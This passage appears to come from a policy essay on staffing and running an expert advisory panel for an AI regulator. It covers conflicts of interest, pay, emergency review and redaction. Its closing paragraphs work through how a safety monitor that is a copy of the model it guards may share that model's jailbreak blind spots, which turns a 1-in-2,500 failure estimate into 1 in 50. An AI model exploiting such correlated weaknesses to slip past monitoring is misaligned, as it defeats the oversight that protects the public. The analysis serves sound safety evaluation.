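The one-year wait is shorter than EFSA's two years because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. At the pace the UN panel cited, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would double three to six times in two years. Old loyalties are more likely to persist after a shorter wait, so recusal continues after the wait ends. In the EU, a court might still find two years too short for work on a rival's product. Members could use free computing credits only if any researcher could get them on equal terms, and the regulator would pay for any other testing they need. It could invite current company engineers to answer questions, but they would leave before the discussion.

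The panel's pay may be too low to recruit someone like Dr Keller. If she advised an AI developer on the terms she has with her bank, she would have to give up €50,000 for 20 days' work and wait a year before joining. The panel would then pay her €60,000 for 60 days' work. She might well refuse, and matching her daily rate would raise the panel's total fees to €2.25 million a year. Taxpayers may find that excessive, but it would be small compared with the harm a serious mistake could cause.

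The panel could also choose subjects itself, though it might then spend time on members' favourite topics. In an emergency the regulator could act at once, but it would have to send its analysis to the panel afterwards, so it couldn't use urgency to avoid review. Someone outside the regulator would rule on conflicts and dismissals. If the regulator didn't reply within 14 days, the panel would publish its advice without the reply. The same official would remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, so the public sometimes couldn't fully check the panel's argument.

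A regulator's staff might have to judge whether criminals could use a new model to plan cyberattacks. If the model fails to refuse 2% of determined attempts, and a separate monitoring program misses 2% of dangerous answers, the staff might multiply the two figures and conclude that one attempt in 2,500 will succeed. A panel member who has built such monitors could ask how this one was built and learn that it is a copy of the same model, so a trick that gets past one may also get past the other. If it always does, one attempt in 50 will succeed.

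The panel doesn't know which figure is more accurate. It recommends testing the monitor on the attacks that have already defeated the model, which would take a week. The regulator can order the test, or it can allow the release and publish its reasons for not testing. If it orders the test and the monitor catches every attack, the company will complain that the panel delayed it a week for nothing, and the regulator will have to defend the precaution.
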